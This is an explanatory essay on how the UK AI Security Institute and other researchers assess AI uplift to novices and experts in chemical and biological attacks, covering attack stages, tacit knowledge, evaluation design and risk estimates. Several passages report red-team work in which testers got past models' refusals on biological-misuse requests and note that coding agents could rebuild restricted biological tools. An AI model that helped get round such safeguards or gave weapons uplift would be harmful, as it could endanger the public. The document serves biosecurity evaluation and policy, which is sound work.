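# Novice and expert uplift in the UK AI Security Institute's chemical and biological threat models

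## Uplift, actors and the barriers to a chemical or biological attack

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude can explain a scientific paper, plan an experiment and suggest why an experiment failed. The same help could serve someone who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon, and a government that takes this risk seriously has to ask which users should worry it most. A novice, without training or laboratory experience in the relevant science, might make progress for the first time. An expert, with a doctorate or equivalent professional experience in the field, can already do a lot and might now do more, or work faster. There are far more novices than experts, but each expert starts much closer to being able to make a weapon.

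The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body responsible for this question. It tests advanced AI systems before and after their release. The government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It has roughly 100 employees, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its chemical and biological team includes virologists, bacteriologists and behavioural scientists, according to AISI's summer 2026 job notice, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*. AISI does not publish the full scope of its methods because the work is sensitive, and outsiders know only parts of its threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by which pathway, and what AI would change.

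### What uplift measures

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. In its first account of its testing, the AI Safety Institute (2024) chose "existing tools such as internet search" as the baseline, so a model adds no uplift when it merely repeats what a search engine would find. This is a demanding comparison because much information is already available. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that even non-experts can find the foundational information for causing biological harm without AI.

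A human uplift study compares similar people with and without access to a model, because the same person can't attempt a task for the first time twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers write 100 problems about failed experiments and a model working alone solves 80 of them. The researchers then give the problems to novices and experts. Half the novices and half the experts can use only internet search, and the rest can also use the model.

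| | Solved with internet only | Solved with internet and model | Gain in problems | Gain as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10 | 25 | 15 | 2.5 times |
| Experts | 40 | 60 | 20 | 1.5 times |

The table omits the model's own score of 80. A developer could truthfully say that this is twice the experts' unaided score of 40, but that comparison only shows how good the model is at the test. It does not show how much the model helps an expert, and it shows even less about how much it helps a novice, who has to ask the right question, recognise a good answer and then act on it. In the example, novices lose 55 of the model's 80 correct answers somewhere in those steps.

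The last two columns also give different results. Novices gained more by ratio and experts gained more by number of problems solved, so someone who already favours one answer can choose the measure that supports it. The same problem arises outside this invented example. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) observe in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field, that states may get less relative uplift from AI because they start from a high level, but that a modest improvement in their capability could matter more in absolute terms.

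Uplift can be negative. In its early testing, the AI Safety Institute found some cases where a model's coaching might help a user more than web search would, but models were also frequently wrong and might leave a novice worse off. In the same publication, the institute reported that models' scores on a set of 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. That rise by itself doesn't show whether any user became more capable. Testing that requires a study like the one by Scale Labs, the research arm of an AI data company, with the biosecurity group SecureBio and university researchers. They compared novices who had a model with novices who had only internet search, and with models working alone.

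Test scores remain popular because tests are cheap to run. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on the risks of current models, treats uplift studies as the most direct way to measure the danger, but uses automated tests as a stand-in to set a preliminary risk level and decide when a fuller study is worth running. This is reasonable because a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to help anyone much, which makes a low score more informative than a high one.

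### The stages of an attack and what stands in the way

An attack takes several steps, and AI might help with one and be useless for the next. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a "biorisk chain" that runs from a malicious or misguided intention, through an idea and a physical agent, to the agent's release. In *Report launch*, which announces a study for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, Nelson and Rose also consider AI's effect on each step separately. A coarser division into planning, acquisition, production and delivery is enough for most purposes and also fits chemical attacks.

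Planning depends mostly on knowledge, especially of which ideas won't work. It takes few resources and leaves few traces. At the acquisition stage, the obstacles are materials, equipment and money, and secrecy starts to matter because suppliers can ask questions. Some of these obstacles have been shrinking for reasons that have little to do with chatbots. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a decline over nearly a century in the cost and expertise that biological weapons require. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points to cheaper supplies and standardised laboratory equipment. The "without AI" baseline used to measure uplift is therefore changing too.

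Production takes hands-on skill and time, because experiments fail and someone has to work out why. Delivery problems have stopped states as well as amateurs. Sandbrink (2023) writes in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that the United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed friendly troops. Iraq never used its biological weapons, probably in part because it wasn't sure they would work.

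Attackers need secrecy at every step, and it gets harder to maintain with each person who joins. According to Sandbrink, the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret limited the Soviet and Iraqi programmes and has probably held back terrorist groups. An AI system that let one person do the work of several specialists would weaken this barrier, even if it provided no new information.

An attacker has to get through every stage, so the chances of success at each stage multiply. Someone with a 50% chance each at planning, acquisition and delivery but only a 1% chance at production has about a 1 in 800 chance of getting through all four. (The numbers are again invented, and real stages are not independent.) A model that raises the chance at planning to 100% improves the overall chance to 1 in 400, while one that raises the chance at production from 1% to 10% improves it to 1 in 80. Help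 with the weakest stage therefore makes far more difference than help with the others. The weakest stage differs between people. For a novice it is plausibly the laboratory work, while a trained scientist may be held up by materials or by the need to avoid detection. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to an international review of the evidence, notes that the assistance AI gives varies from stage to stage. Chan and colleagues therefore want future studies to measure information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately.

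### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Knowledge and skill overlap, and the usual distinction is between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be written down in a textbook or protocol. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice or from colleagues, and that written instructions do not fully convey. Anthropic's examples are the subtle visual signs a scientist uses to judge when a reaction is ready, and the parts of a procedure that nobody wrote down.

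Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons and failed. Its attempts illustrate gaps in both explicit and tacit knowledge. According to one hypothesis that Sandbrink reports, the cult's lead scientist, Seiichi Endo, did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. That is explicit knowledge, which a chatbot could have given him in a sentence. In a separate effort, Endo had the relevant written protocols but still could not make the procedure work. There he lacked something closer to tacit knowledge, and Sandbrink thinks he might have succeeded with an AI assistant to help him troubleshoot. Nobody can check this, and the cult had other reasons for failing.

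Sandbrink distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge because AI should affect them differently. "Somatic" tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as the muscle memory of handling a pipette, and a chatbot largely doesn't affect it, though a laboratory robot might. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments to a procedure that people could put into words but seldom do. "Communal" tacit knowledge is spread across specialists in different fields, so no one person has all of it. A model that has learned from the literature of many fields and can answer questions about a particular failure might supply a good part of the weak and communal kinds. A novice is short of all three. An expert has the physical skill and the weak tacit knowledge of one speciality, and is likely to be missing mainly what specialists in neighbouring fields know, which is where a model looks most useful.

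There is disagreement about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a discussion among more than 50 specialists, who named tacit knowledge and access to equipment and materials as reasons why clean estimates of uplift are hard to produce. The summary warns against assuming either that a model's impressive answer will translate into laboratory capability or that today's bottlenecks will last.

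### How chemical and biological cases differ

AISI puts chemical and biological misuse under one heading, but the two differ in what stops people and in how bad the outcome could be. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, stresses that biological agents can replicate themselves, so that a small release can grow into a worldwide disaster. Chemical agents cannot. The harm from a chemical attack depends on how much the attacker manages to make and spread, which puts the weight on materials, quantity and the risk of discovery while making them. With a contagious agent the quantity matters much less and the difficulty moves to getting a living thing to behave as intended. (Toxins, and organisms that do not pass between people, sit nearer to the chemical case.)

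Aum Shinrikyo's record fits this, though it is only one group. Its chemical attack killed people, while its biological programme failed. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an advocacy organisation, describes chemical attacks by non-state groups and rogue states over the last fifty years as isolated and small in scale. It dates the end of declared national stockpiles to July 2023.

A chemical attack therefore looks easier to carry out than a biological one, but its worst case is far less severe. Most testers have focused on biological attacks because of that difference in severity. Anthropic made biological weapons the main initial focus of its evaluations because of the possible consequences, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* puts biological threats first and includes chemical ones for completeness. As a result, there is less evidence about chemical uplift, and findings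 from virology do not automatically apply to it.

### Lowering the floor and raising the ceiling

Much of the debate about novices and experts goes back to a distinction that Sandbrink, then at Oxford University, drew in 2023 between large language models, which learn from text and answer in text, and what he called biological design tools, which learn from biological data and help to design proteins or other biological agents. He argued that language models would mainly lower barriers by putting existing capabilities within reach of more people, while design tools would mainly raise the ceiling by letting sophisticated groups do things that nobody could do before. The usual shorthand is that AI may "lower the floor" or "raise the ceiling". The Federation of American Scientists calls these effects diffusion and amplification.

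Sandbrink used a four-cell grid to compare the risks when people have language models, design tools, both or neither. With neither, most people cannot obtain biological agents and only a few actors could cause large-scale harm. Language models alone let more people do what is already possible. Design tools alone increase the harm those few capable actors could cause. Together, the tools let more people cause this greater harm, and Sandbrink called their interaction a crucial area to follow. He described the risks as largely speculative at the time and asked for studies that compare AI with the internet.

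Lowering the floor helps trained people as well as complete beginners, though people often associate the floor with novices and the ceiling with experts. Sandbrink thinks a language model might have helped Endo, who had a doctorate in virology; a microbiologist who worked for al-Qaeda; and the researchers of Iraq's state programme. These trained people failed, or might have failed, at something already known to be possible, often because the problem lay a little outside their own field. Sandbrink also expects that design tools, which are associated with the ceiling, may eventually lower barriers too, if their designs come to work without laboratory testing.

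The slogan about the floor and the ceiling therefore conflates who receives the help with what harm becomes possible. The case this makes easiest to miss is an expert who uses an ordinary chatbot to cause a known kind of harm sooner or more reliably. This doesn't raise the ceiling, because the kind of harm is already known, and it doesn't seem to raise the floor either, because the person is not a novice.

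The AI Security Institute (AISI) has mostly published tests of general-purpose language models, which are the main subject of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, covering two years of testing. By the summer of 2026, it was also recruiting a researcher to study specialised biological models, including those that generate new designs, and to check whether their computational results hold up in experiments.

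## How the UK AI Security Institute separates novices from experts

AISI has published no single document that explains how it distinguishes novices from experts. Readers have to piece the distinction together from documents published between February 2024 and autumn 2026, including progress reports, blog posts and one long report on trends. The wording varies between them. Some differences reflect changes in how AISI tests models, but others probably exist only because different people were writing for different purposes.

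### Attackers with no stated skill level

AISI's early statements of purpose mention attackers but not how skilled they are. In *Third progress report*, Hogarth (2024), the institute's chair, wrote on 5 February that its misuse testing would assess whether AI systems "meaningfully lower barriers for human attackers". Four days later the AI Safety Institute stated the same aim in almost the same words, with "bad actors" in place of "human attackers". The change seems to matter little, since both phrases cover a lone amateur as well as a team of trained microbiologists. Lowering barriers suggests helping amateurs, who face the most barriers, but experts can also get stuck, as Aum Shinrikyo's lead scientist did despite having a doctorate.

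The same February publication mentions novices in a case study about cyber attacks. The institute worked with Trail of Bits, a security company whose experts divided an attack into stages and each stage into tasks, then scored models on each task against expert performance. The experts judged that a model might make a novice more capable or faster on a limited number of tasks. The institute did not measure how people performed without a model, so the exercise was not an uplift study.

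The same group of projects led to the warning that a model's mistakes might leave a novice worse off. The projects covered several fields, and the institute did not tie the warning to chemistry or biology. It probably concerned novices in particular because an expert is more likely to notice that an answer is wrong before spending time acting on it.

The institute also mentioned skill when discussing safeguards, the measures developers use to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. It found that the more sophisticated ways around them took only a couple of hours and that relatively low-skilled people could use them. "Skill" here means skill at manipulating a chatbot, which has little to do with laboratory training, so a virologist may lack it.

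### The question set of May 2024

AISI (2024) extended the distinction to chemistry and biology in May 2024, when it described a test of five publicly available models, which it identified only by colours. It gave them more than 600 unpublished, expert-written questions in four areas.

| Area | What a correct answer requires | Experts behind the human score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic biology | Knowledge common in textbooks and online | Two answered each question |
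| Advanced biology | Knowledge from specific papers or laboratory experience | Eleven, each answering some of the questions |
| Advanced chemistry | Knowledge from specific papers or laboratory experience | Three answered each question |
| Automating biology | Detailed understanding of laboratory robots or of laboratories that take orders remotely | Three answered each question |

AISI worded some questions the way a novice looking for information might, and others the way an expert hoping to speed up their work might. Novice questions are hard because they often contain a misconception that the model has to detect before it can answer correctly, and expert questions are hard because they cover niche topics or use scientific jargon.

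An invented example about yoghurt shows the difference. Someone making it for the first time asks how long to boil the milk after adding the starter culture. Boiling kills the culture, so any number of minutes would be wrong, and a good assistant has to say so even though the user didn't ask. A dairy microbiologist might ask how to change the balance between two bacterial strains so that the yoghurt stops souring in the fridge. That question contains no mistake, but few people could answer it. A model could be good at correcting the novice's mistake and poor at answering the expert's question, or the reverse.

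The four areas do not run in order from novice to expert, because a novice can ask an advanced question without knowing it, and an expert may need a textbook fact from outside their own speciality. The area on automation doesn't fit the distinction neatly either, because someone who can send work to a robot or an outside laboratory needs less of the physical skill that a chatbot largely can't supply. AISI did not say whether this was its reason for including the area.

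AISI based the human score on people with doctorates or relevant work experience, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Most of the models performed about as well as these experts. One gave incomplete answers more often, and another was marginally weaker. A third model did better than the experts at proposing approaches to problems in advanced biology. Some models made up function names when asked how to write code for laboratory robots. AISI concluded that people could use models to obtain expert-level knowledge of biology and chemistry.

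The finding of "about as well as experts" is rough, because it rests on a small number of experts and an imperfect grader. AISI marked the answers with another AI model, which rarely accepted an answer that human graders had rejected (less than 1% of the time) but often differed from them on which answers deserved partial credit. Agreement between the AI grader and the humans was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.8 among the humans. Even so, a gap with experts large enough to matter would probably have shown up.

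A bigger limitation for understanding novices is that AISI reported the results by subject area, not by question wording. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the models caught novices' misconceptions more or less often than they coped with experts' jargon. AISI also compared the models with experts throughout, including on the questions meant to sound like a novice's. A good score on those questions means that a novice who asked them would get sound advice, but it does not show whether the novice could act on it. AISI said in the same post that it was running randomised uplift studies and working with government experts to test the capabilities most relevant to national security.

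### Deciding who the user is

Later in 2024, AISI's Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explained the thinking behind such questions in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*. They advise test writers to consider who is asking the question, from laypeople to subject experts. A layperson's question can include a common misconception, while a more sophisticated user's question can combine different fields of research. This fits Sandbrink's point that specialists often lack knowledge from neighbouring fields. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen also say their colleagues often slipped into writing questions that read like an exam. That matters because an exam question usually contains only the relevant facts, while a person with a failed experiment often doesn't know which facts are relevant.

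They also describe developing the questions together with the risk models, AISI's term for much the same thing as threat models. Results from early question sets helped AISI write more detailed risk models, which led it to regroup and expand the questions. So the novice and expert wording of May 2024 was partly a way of finding out who is most dangerous, rather than the result of a finished analysis.

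By October 2024, AISI had stated that it aimed to match each test to the actor of concern. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a test concerned with harm from an inexperienced person should use prompts that reflect that person's limited experience, for example prompts taken from recorded conversations between such people and AI systems. The people the model is compared with should also be experts or non-experts, depending on the risk. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen had explained why a month earlier. Experts with plenty of time and web access show roughly the best that people can do, while novices under time pressure are closer to an average user without AI. A model might far outperform the novices but fall short of the experts, and whether that is alarming depends on which group the tester is worried about.

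The October post also contains AISI's closest equivalent to the floor and the ceiling. Its examples of capability thresholds included capabilities that would remove existing barriers for malicious actors and capabilities that would unlock new ways of causing harm. AISI did not assign either to novices or experts. Elsewhere in the post, it distinguished help that provides specialist skills from help that makes work more efficient through automation. One could infer that the first kind suits novices, who lack those skills, and the second suits experts, who would more naturally want efficiency, but AISI did not say this.

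Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model by adjusting its prompts, tools and settings. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen write that AISI would ideally repeat this for each group of users, with only the tools that group could realistically obtain. In practice AISI did it once, with the widest range of techniques it thought might help, so every score estimates what highly skilled users could achieve. They call this a compromise and argue, sensibly, that tools confined to experts today may reach ordinary chatbots soon. But AISI still put its novice-style questions to a model that professionals had tuned. A real novice typing into a chat window would probably have got somewhat worse answers, and so might an experienced biologist who knew little about AI.

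The time each test takes also influences which comparisons AISI makes. In the same October post, AISI said it was working towards three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days and can cover many subjects. If they show something concerning, AISI adds manual work and some testing by experts, which takes one to two weeks. It considers uplift studies only at the top tier, which can take several weeks. Every new model can therefore have a score to compare with an expert's, but few will be tested in a study with human participants.

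Ilott and Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* that "representative users" attempt potentially harmful tasks in those studies, and gave novices and computer science undergraduates as examples. The undergraduates, presumably included for cyber tasks, have some of the relevant training and so are neither novices nor experts. This suggests that AISI already thought in terms of more than two classes of user in 2024.

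*Long-Form Tasks*, a December 2024 post by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes the user differently again, as a scientist who is learning about a new field or planning and carrying out an experiment. It sets out to measure how helpful models are as assistants to such scientists. Sandbrink, who had written about floors and ceilings the year before, was by then working on AISI's tests. Someone learning about a new field could be a beginner or a professor from a neighbouring department. The post stresses a model's ability to tailor complex knowledge to the person asking, which would be useful to both.

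Governments were no more specific about users when they discussed the problem together. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers agreed that advanced models should not have certain capabilities without appropriate safeguards. Ilott and Leung report that the negotiated text singled out offensive capabilities relating to chemical and biological weapons, but their summary does not mention who would be using the model. The phrase "non-state actors", which is common in arms-control documents, would not separate novices from experts either, because it covers everyone outside government, from a teenager to Aum Shinrikyo's virologist.

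### What AISI disclosed in 2025

AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, lists "dual-use science" among six areas of risk. The term covers AI systems that are good at scientific work and could help with both beneficial and harmful research. According to a footnote, the document does not cover the details of this work.

The section on cyber attacks in the same agenda gives some idea of what the missing details might be. AISI wanted to learn how much expertise a person needs to get a particular capability out of a model. It planned uplift studies with less sophisticated actors to see whether AI would bring new people into cyber crime. It used teams of cyber and AI specialists to simulate more sophisticated attackers. These teams probed a model to find the limit of what it could do and how little human input it needed. The chemical and biological team may well divide its work in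 a similar way, since AISI had already described the same kinds of test in that field, but the agenda does not confirm this.

In December 2025, the AI Security Institute wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that some of the barriers limiting risky research to trained specialists were eroding. It reported that non-experts with access to a model were more likely to write a workable laboratory plan than people with only the internet, and that novices could succeed at hard wet-lab tasks with a model's help. These findings about people go well beyond the cyber experts' judgements of February 2024.

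The chapter on chemistry and biology refers to "novices", "non-experts" and "people without a scientific background", but does not specify how many years of study or how much laboratory experience each term allows. The three terms may be interchangeable. But a biology graduate who has never worked in a laboratory could be a novice at laboratory work and still have a scientific background, and would probably benefit more from a model than someone who last studied biology at school. Without definitions, readers cannot tell whether AISI's results apply to the graduate, the person who stopped at school or both.

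The same report describes tests whose questions combine photographs and text. AISI based the questions on problems a novice would face when trying to follow laboratory instructions, such as possible contamination or an unclear instrument reading, and worded them as a novice would when asking for help. It then compared the models' answers with those of experts. Pairing novices' questions with experts' answers makes sense if the aim is to find out whether someone working alone could get advice as good as a knowledgeable colleague's.

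### Experts as users, yardsticks and testers

AISI's publications use "expert" to mean the user a model helps, the person whose score AISI compares with the model's, or the person who tests the model. Almost all the published numbers come from comparing scores. Readers who don't notice this can easily overestimate how much AISI has shown about models helping experts.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published very little about experts as users. Some of the May 2024 questions were written as if from experts in a hurry, but no expert worked with a model in that test. In the Trends Report, AISI suggested that AI tools might shorten the design of plasmids, which are circular pieces of DNA with many uses in biology, from weeks to days. That would help trained people, and it would also open the work to people without the specialist computing skills it used to require. But AISI based the estimate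 on what AI agents could do and did not time scientists with and without them. The agents also still had trouble completing a design from start to finish.

AISI often measures models against experts. On its main question sets, experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and by 2025 the best models had exceeded the experts' score by up to 60%. In biology, a 60% lead means a score of about 61% (1.6 × 38), which is still far from perfect.

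The value of the expert baseline depends on who the experts were and how hard they tried. AISI counted people with doctorates in relevant subjects, but it also counted "equivalent professionals", such as people with four or more years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that background may know a great deal about biological threats but be unable to troubleshoot a failed experiment. AISI does not say how many of its experts came from policy. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen also found that some people made little effort on hard questions when paid a fixed amount per answer plus a bonus for correct ones, entering a short wrong answer and moving on. They reduced the problem by working with people they had known for a long time and by asking colleagues how they would cheat the payment scheme. Either weakness would lower the experts' score and make the models look better by comparison. The size of the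 effect is unknown, but it seems unlikely to explain a lead as large as 60%.

Experts also do much of the testing. They write the questions and the marking instructions, and for each set of questions they typically grade 50 answers from a new model to check the automated grader. They also question models at length about scenarios of concern and try to break safeguards. The Trends Report describes two models released six months apart. An expert used a publicly known weakness to get the first to answer requests about biological misuse in ten minutes, but needed more than seven hours to do the same with the second. AISI expected that a novice, again meaning someone new to manipulating models who could be a very good biologist, would take far longer to develop a similar attack.

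This testing comes closest of all AISI's work with experts to showing what a model could do for a skilled attacker, because a skilled person tries to get as much as possible out of the model. However, it doesn't include a comparison with similarly skilled people working without the model.

Scores showing that models outperform experts don't, on their own, establish how much experts would gain from using them. Experts might gain little, in which case the danger now lies in giving expert knowledge to everyone else, or they might gain a lot from help that goes beyond their own knowledge. In the Trends Report, AISI said it would look at how AI affects the pace of scientific research and the success of "a range of users". That range could include trained scientists, but AISI did not say which users it had in mind.

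### What AISI has not published

Before the Trends Report, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions, but in late November 2026, almost a year later, it listed no second edition on its blog.

The blog listed two chemical and biological posts for 2026, both dated 26 October, compared with at least ten on cyber. In one, AISI tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information, and considered what this means for attempts to control access to them. In the other, it examined removing dangerous data before training as a safeguard for protein models whose weights anyone can download. AISI found this safeguard effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further.

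Both posts are about specialised biological models, which people usually associate with experts. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that coding agents could help people modify or build harmful biological tools and so get around safeguards. If an agent can do the programming, restricting a tool to approved scientists gives less protection, and a user needs less expertise to obtain the tool. The user would still have to know what to do with the tool's output.

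The most important thing AISI has not published is its full chemical and biological threat model. It has not said publicly how it categorises possible attackers, how likely it thinks each kind is to attempt an attack, or where it expects each to fail. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute said that it kept its methods confidential to prevent anyone from using them to manipulate the results. In October AISI added that detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might follow them. Both reasons are good, and the second probably applies more strongly to chemistry and biology than to most of AISI's work.

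In October 2024, AISI said that it had begun to identify the capabilities that should trigger action, and that it eventually wanted to decide in advance which test results would count as crossing a threshold. The Trends Report gives no such thresholds and mentions only that AISI compares models with those that AI companies have set for themselves. The report's chapter on chemistry and biology also doesn't describe any trial in which trained scientists worked with and without a model.

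AISI's published studies of people mostly concern novices, but this doesn't mean it worries more about them. Ilott and Leung said that AISI could not release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. A study of how much a model helps a trained virologist would be among the hardest to release, especially if it found that the model helped a lot.

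## The case for putting novice uplift first

AISI has not said publicly which users worry it most, but other organisations have argued that novices should come first. In September 2025 Anthropic said that, after consulting biodefence specialists, it was concentrating on whether its models could help non-experts produce biological threats, though this was far from the only scenario in which AI could add to the risk. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a study for the AI policy non-profit GovAI, sets out the reasoning most clearly. It argues that the risk AI adds is what matters. On this view, a chatbot may make someone dangerous who couldn't previously make a weapon, whereas people who already could don't need its help.

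### The novice's pathway

The novice in this argument works alone or in a small group. Righetti studies "lone wolves", whom he defines as one to five people who want to cause harm and take no orders from a terrorist organisation or a state. Aum Shinrikyo was too large to meet this definition. The definition does not depend on skill, and two of his examples were highly educated: Ted Kaczynski, the former professor who sent mail bombs, and Bruce Ivins, the microbiologist whom investigators suspected of sending anthrax letters in 2001.

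Novices would try to reproduce an agent that scientists have already described in published papers, so they would not have to invent one. Many of the specialists Righetti interviewed thought an individual, especially a non-expert, was unlikely to discover a new virus capable of causing a pandemic, since professional research groups struggle to do so. The novice would still have to understand the published work, obtain materials, get the agent to work in an improvised laboratory and release it without being caught.

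On this view, most novices would fail in the laboratory because they lack tacit knowledge and troubleshooting skills. Many of Righetti's interviewees thought that obtaining materials and avoiding detection would be considerably easier than the laboratory work. A chatbot that helps with that work would therefore help novices where they are weakest.

Specialists disagree about how hard the laboratory work is. Some told Righetti that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to reproduce a known virus outside their speciality, while others said most novices could manage it with online courses. He also cites a 2024 assessment by 12 specialists, who put a novice's chance of success at 0–5% and a highly skilled individual's at 55–75%.

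### Why lack of skill has protected the public

Few people want to kill large numbers of strangers, few could make a biological weapon, and hardly anyone is in both groups. According to a review that Righetti cites, terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, five of them in the anthrax letter attacks. He reports that the usual explanation for why no one has deliberately started an epidemic is technical difficulty, which makes attempts fail and discourages people from trying.

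Anthropic describes the cost and scarcity of materials as a "passive" biodefence, one that nobody designed and that improvements in biotechnology may already have weakened. If AI weakens the skill barrier as well, public safety will depend more on suppliers checking their orders, on the police, and on few people wanting to carry out such an attack.

AI could change how much time and effort an attack takes, even if, as a sceptic might object, a determined person could eventually learn everything a chatbot knows from a search engine. A forum post, *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism*, argues that capability is better understood as the time and effort a person would need than as something they either have or lack. AI was never a requirement, since the Rajneeshee cult carried out a biological attack in Oregon long before chatbots existed.

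Time matters because most people give up. Righetti estimates, from past plots and forecasters' judgements, that the number of would-be attackers still trying halves each time the duration doubles. Of those willing to spend a month on it, about 32% would last three months and 8% a year. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 specialists and 22 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good forecasting record, related questions. The median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of producing a known virus after three months' work and a 7% chance after a year. A model that let novices do a year's work in three months would therefore help many people who would otherwise have given up. That would be a large speed-up, however, and a model that helped only the most patient novices would make much less difference.

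The skill barrier can't be the only thing protecting the public. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could already make a known virus and overcome the practical obstacles, yet no terrorist has started an epidemic. Most of the people who could start one evidently don't want to. The skill barrier helps by keeping the capable group small enough that it rarely includes someone who wants to.

### The argument from numbers

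The case for novices rests on there being so many of them. A simple formula shows how their number can outweigh their poor chances:

**expected harm = willing actors × probability of success × harm per success**

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 novices and 5 experts are willing to attempt an attack.

| | Willing people | Success without AI | Success with AI | Expected attacks without AI | Expected attacks with AI | Attacks added |
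|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Experts | 5 | 5% | 15% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Each expert gains far more from AI than each novice (10 percentage points versus 0.09), but AI adds more novice attacks than expert attacks because there are 200 times as many novices. With AI, novices overtake experts as the larger threat. Someone could therefore accept that experts are more dangerous today and still want to test novice uplift first.

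So far the example treats all attacks as equally harmful. With these figures, the ranking reverses if an expert's attack is more than 1.8 times as harmful as a novice's. If it is ten times as harmful, for example, AI adds 0.9 units of harm through novices and 5 through experts. A factor of 1.8 isn't a large gap, considering that a novice might manage only a small attack with a known agent.

The real values are hard to estimate. Successful attacks are too rare to provide a reliable rate, and foiled or abandoned attempts may never appear in public records. Righetti mentions about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, as well as specialists who believe that more than ten people a year intend to use it. The probability of success is also hard to measure. The Federation of American Scientists lists uncertain biological data and differences between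 settings among the obstacles to quantifying AI's effect.

The terms also affect one another. If people hear that AI has made an attack feasible, more of them may try. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if science graduates' success in the laboratory rises to 10% and nothing else changes. If one graduate in a million also became willing to try each year, expected annual deaths would exceed 100,000.

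### GovAI's estimate for lone attackers

Righetti's model breaks the formula into six parts. He starts with the number of people who have a given level of education and enough money to equip a small laboratory, and multiplies that by the share who would try in a given year. He divides success into laboratory work and everything outside it, including obtaining materials, avoiding the police and releasing the virus. For harm, he assumes about a 20% chance that a release kills more than 10,000 people and, if it does, an average of 2.5 million deaths, based mainly on natural epidemics.

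He used historical cases to estimate how many people would try. One database lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and about half of those people appear to have had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). About two of these graduates resembled someone who might have tried to start an epidemic, which suggests a yearly rate of roughly 0.01 per million STEM graduates. Assassination attempts on American presidents gave him a rate of about 0.1 per million. He settled on 0.03 per million for STEM graduates and a rate ten times higher for biologists with doctorates, because they know more about the option and are more likely to succeed.

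He then imagined a future AI system that, in a trial, raises by 10 percentage points the share of STEM graduates who can produce a known virus within three months. The system also helps them write attack plans that a panel of specialists judges satisfactory. The table gives his central estimates, with an arrow where AI changes them.

| | Biologists with doctorates and laboratory training | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
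|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

(Righetti's summary tables label the third row as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but his calculation treats it as the share who succeed. His figure for the two less trained groups also varies, from 26% to 33% in the tables and up to 50% in the text.)

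In this scenario the number of people able to carry out an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. This is an average that reflects a small chance of an enormous death toll, and in most years nobody would die. Righetti's 90% range for deaths in the AI scenario is very wide, from about 1,000 to 305,000.

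Multiplying his central estimates separately for each group also gives the yearly chance of a release, whether or not it becomes an epidemic. Biologists with doctorates account for about three quarters of today's risk but only about an eighth of the increase from AI. STEM graduates account for two thirds of the increase and everyone else for a fifth, a pattern that resembles the invented example. If AI made people more capable but no more willing, the total increase would be roughly half as large, and the biologists' share of it would still be only about a quarter.

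This supports the case for novices less clearly than it appears to. "STEM graduates" includes engineers who have never used a pipette as well as biology graduates with months of laboratory work, and Righetti gives them all the same chance of success. The people with the least training add much less risk than the graduates, even though they are ten times as numerous. He also chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able today, which leaves AI more room to make a difference. The model leaves out organised groups and states, so it can't show that lone attackers matter more.

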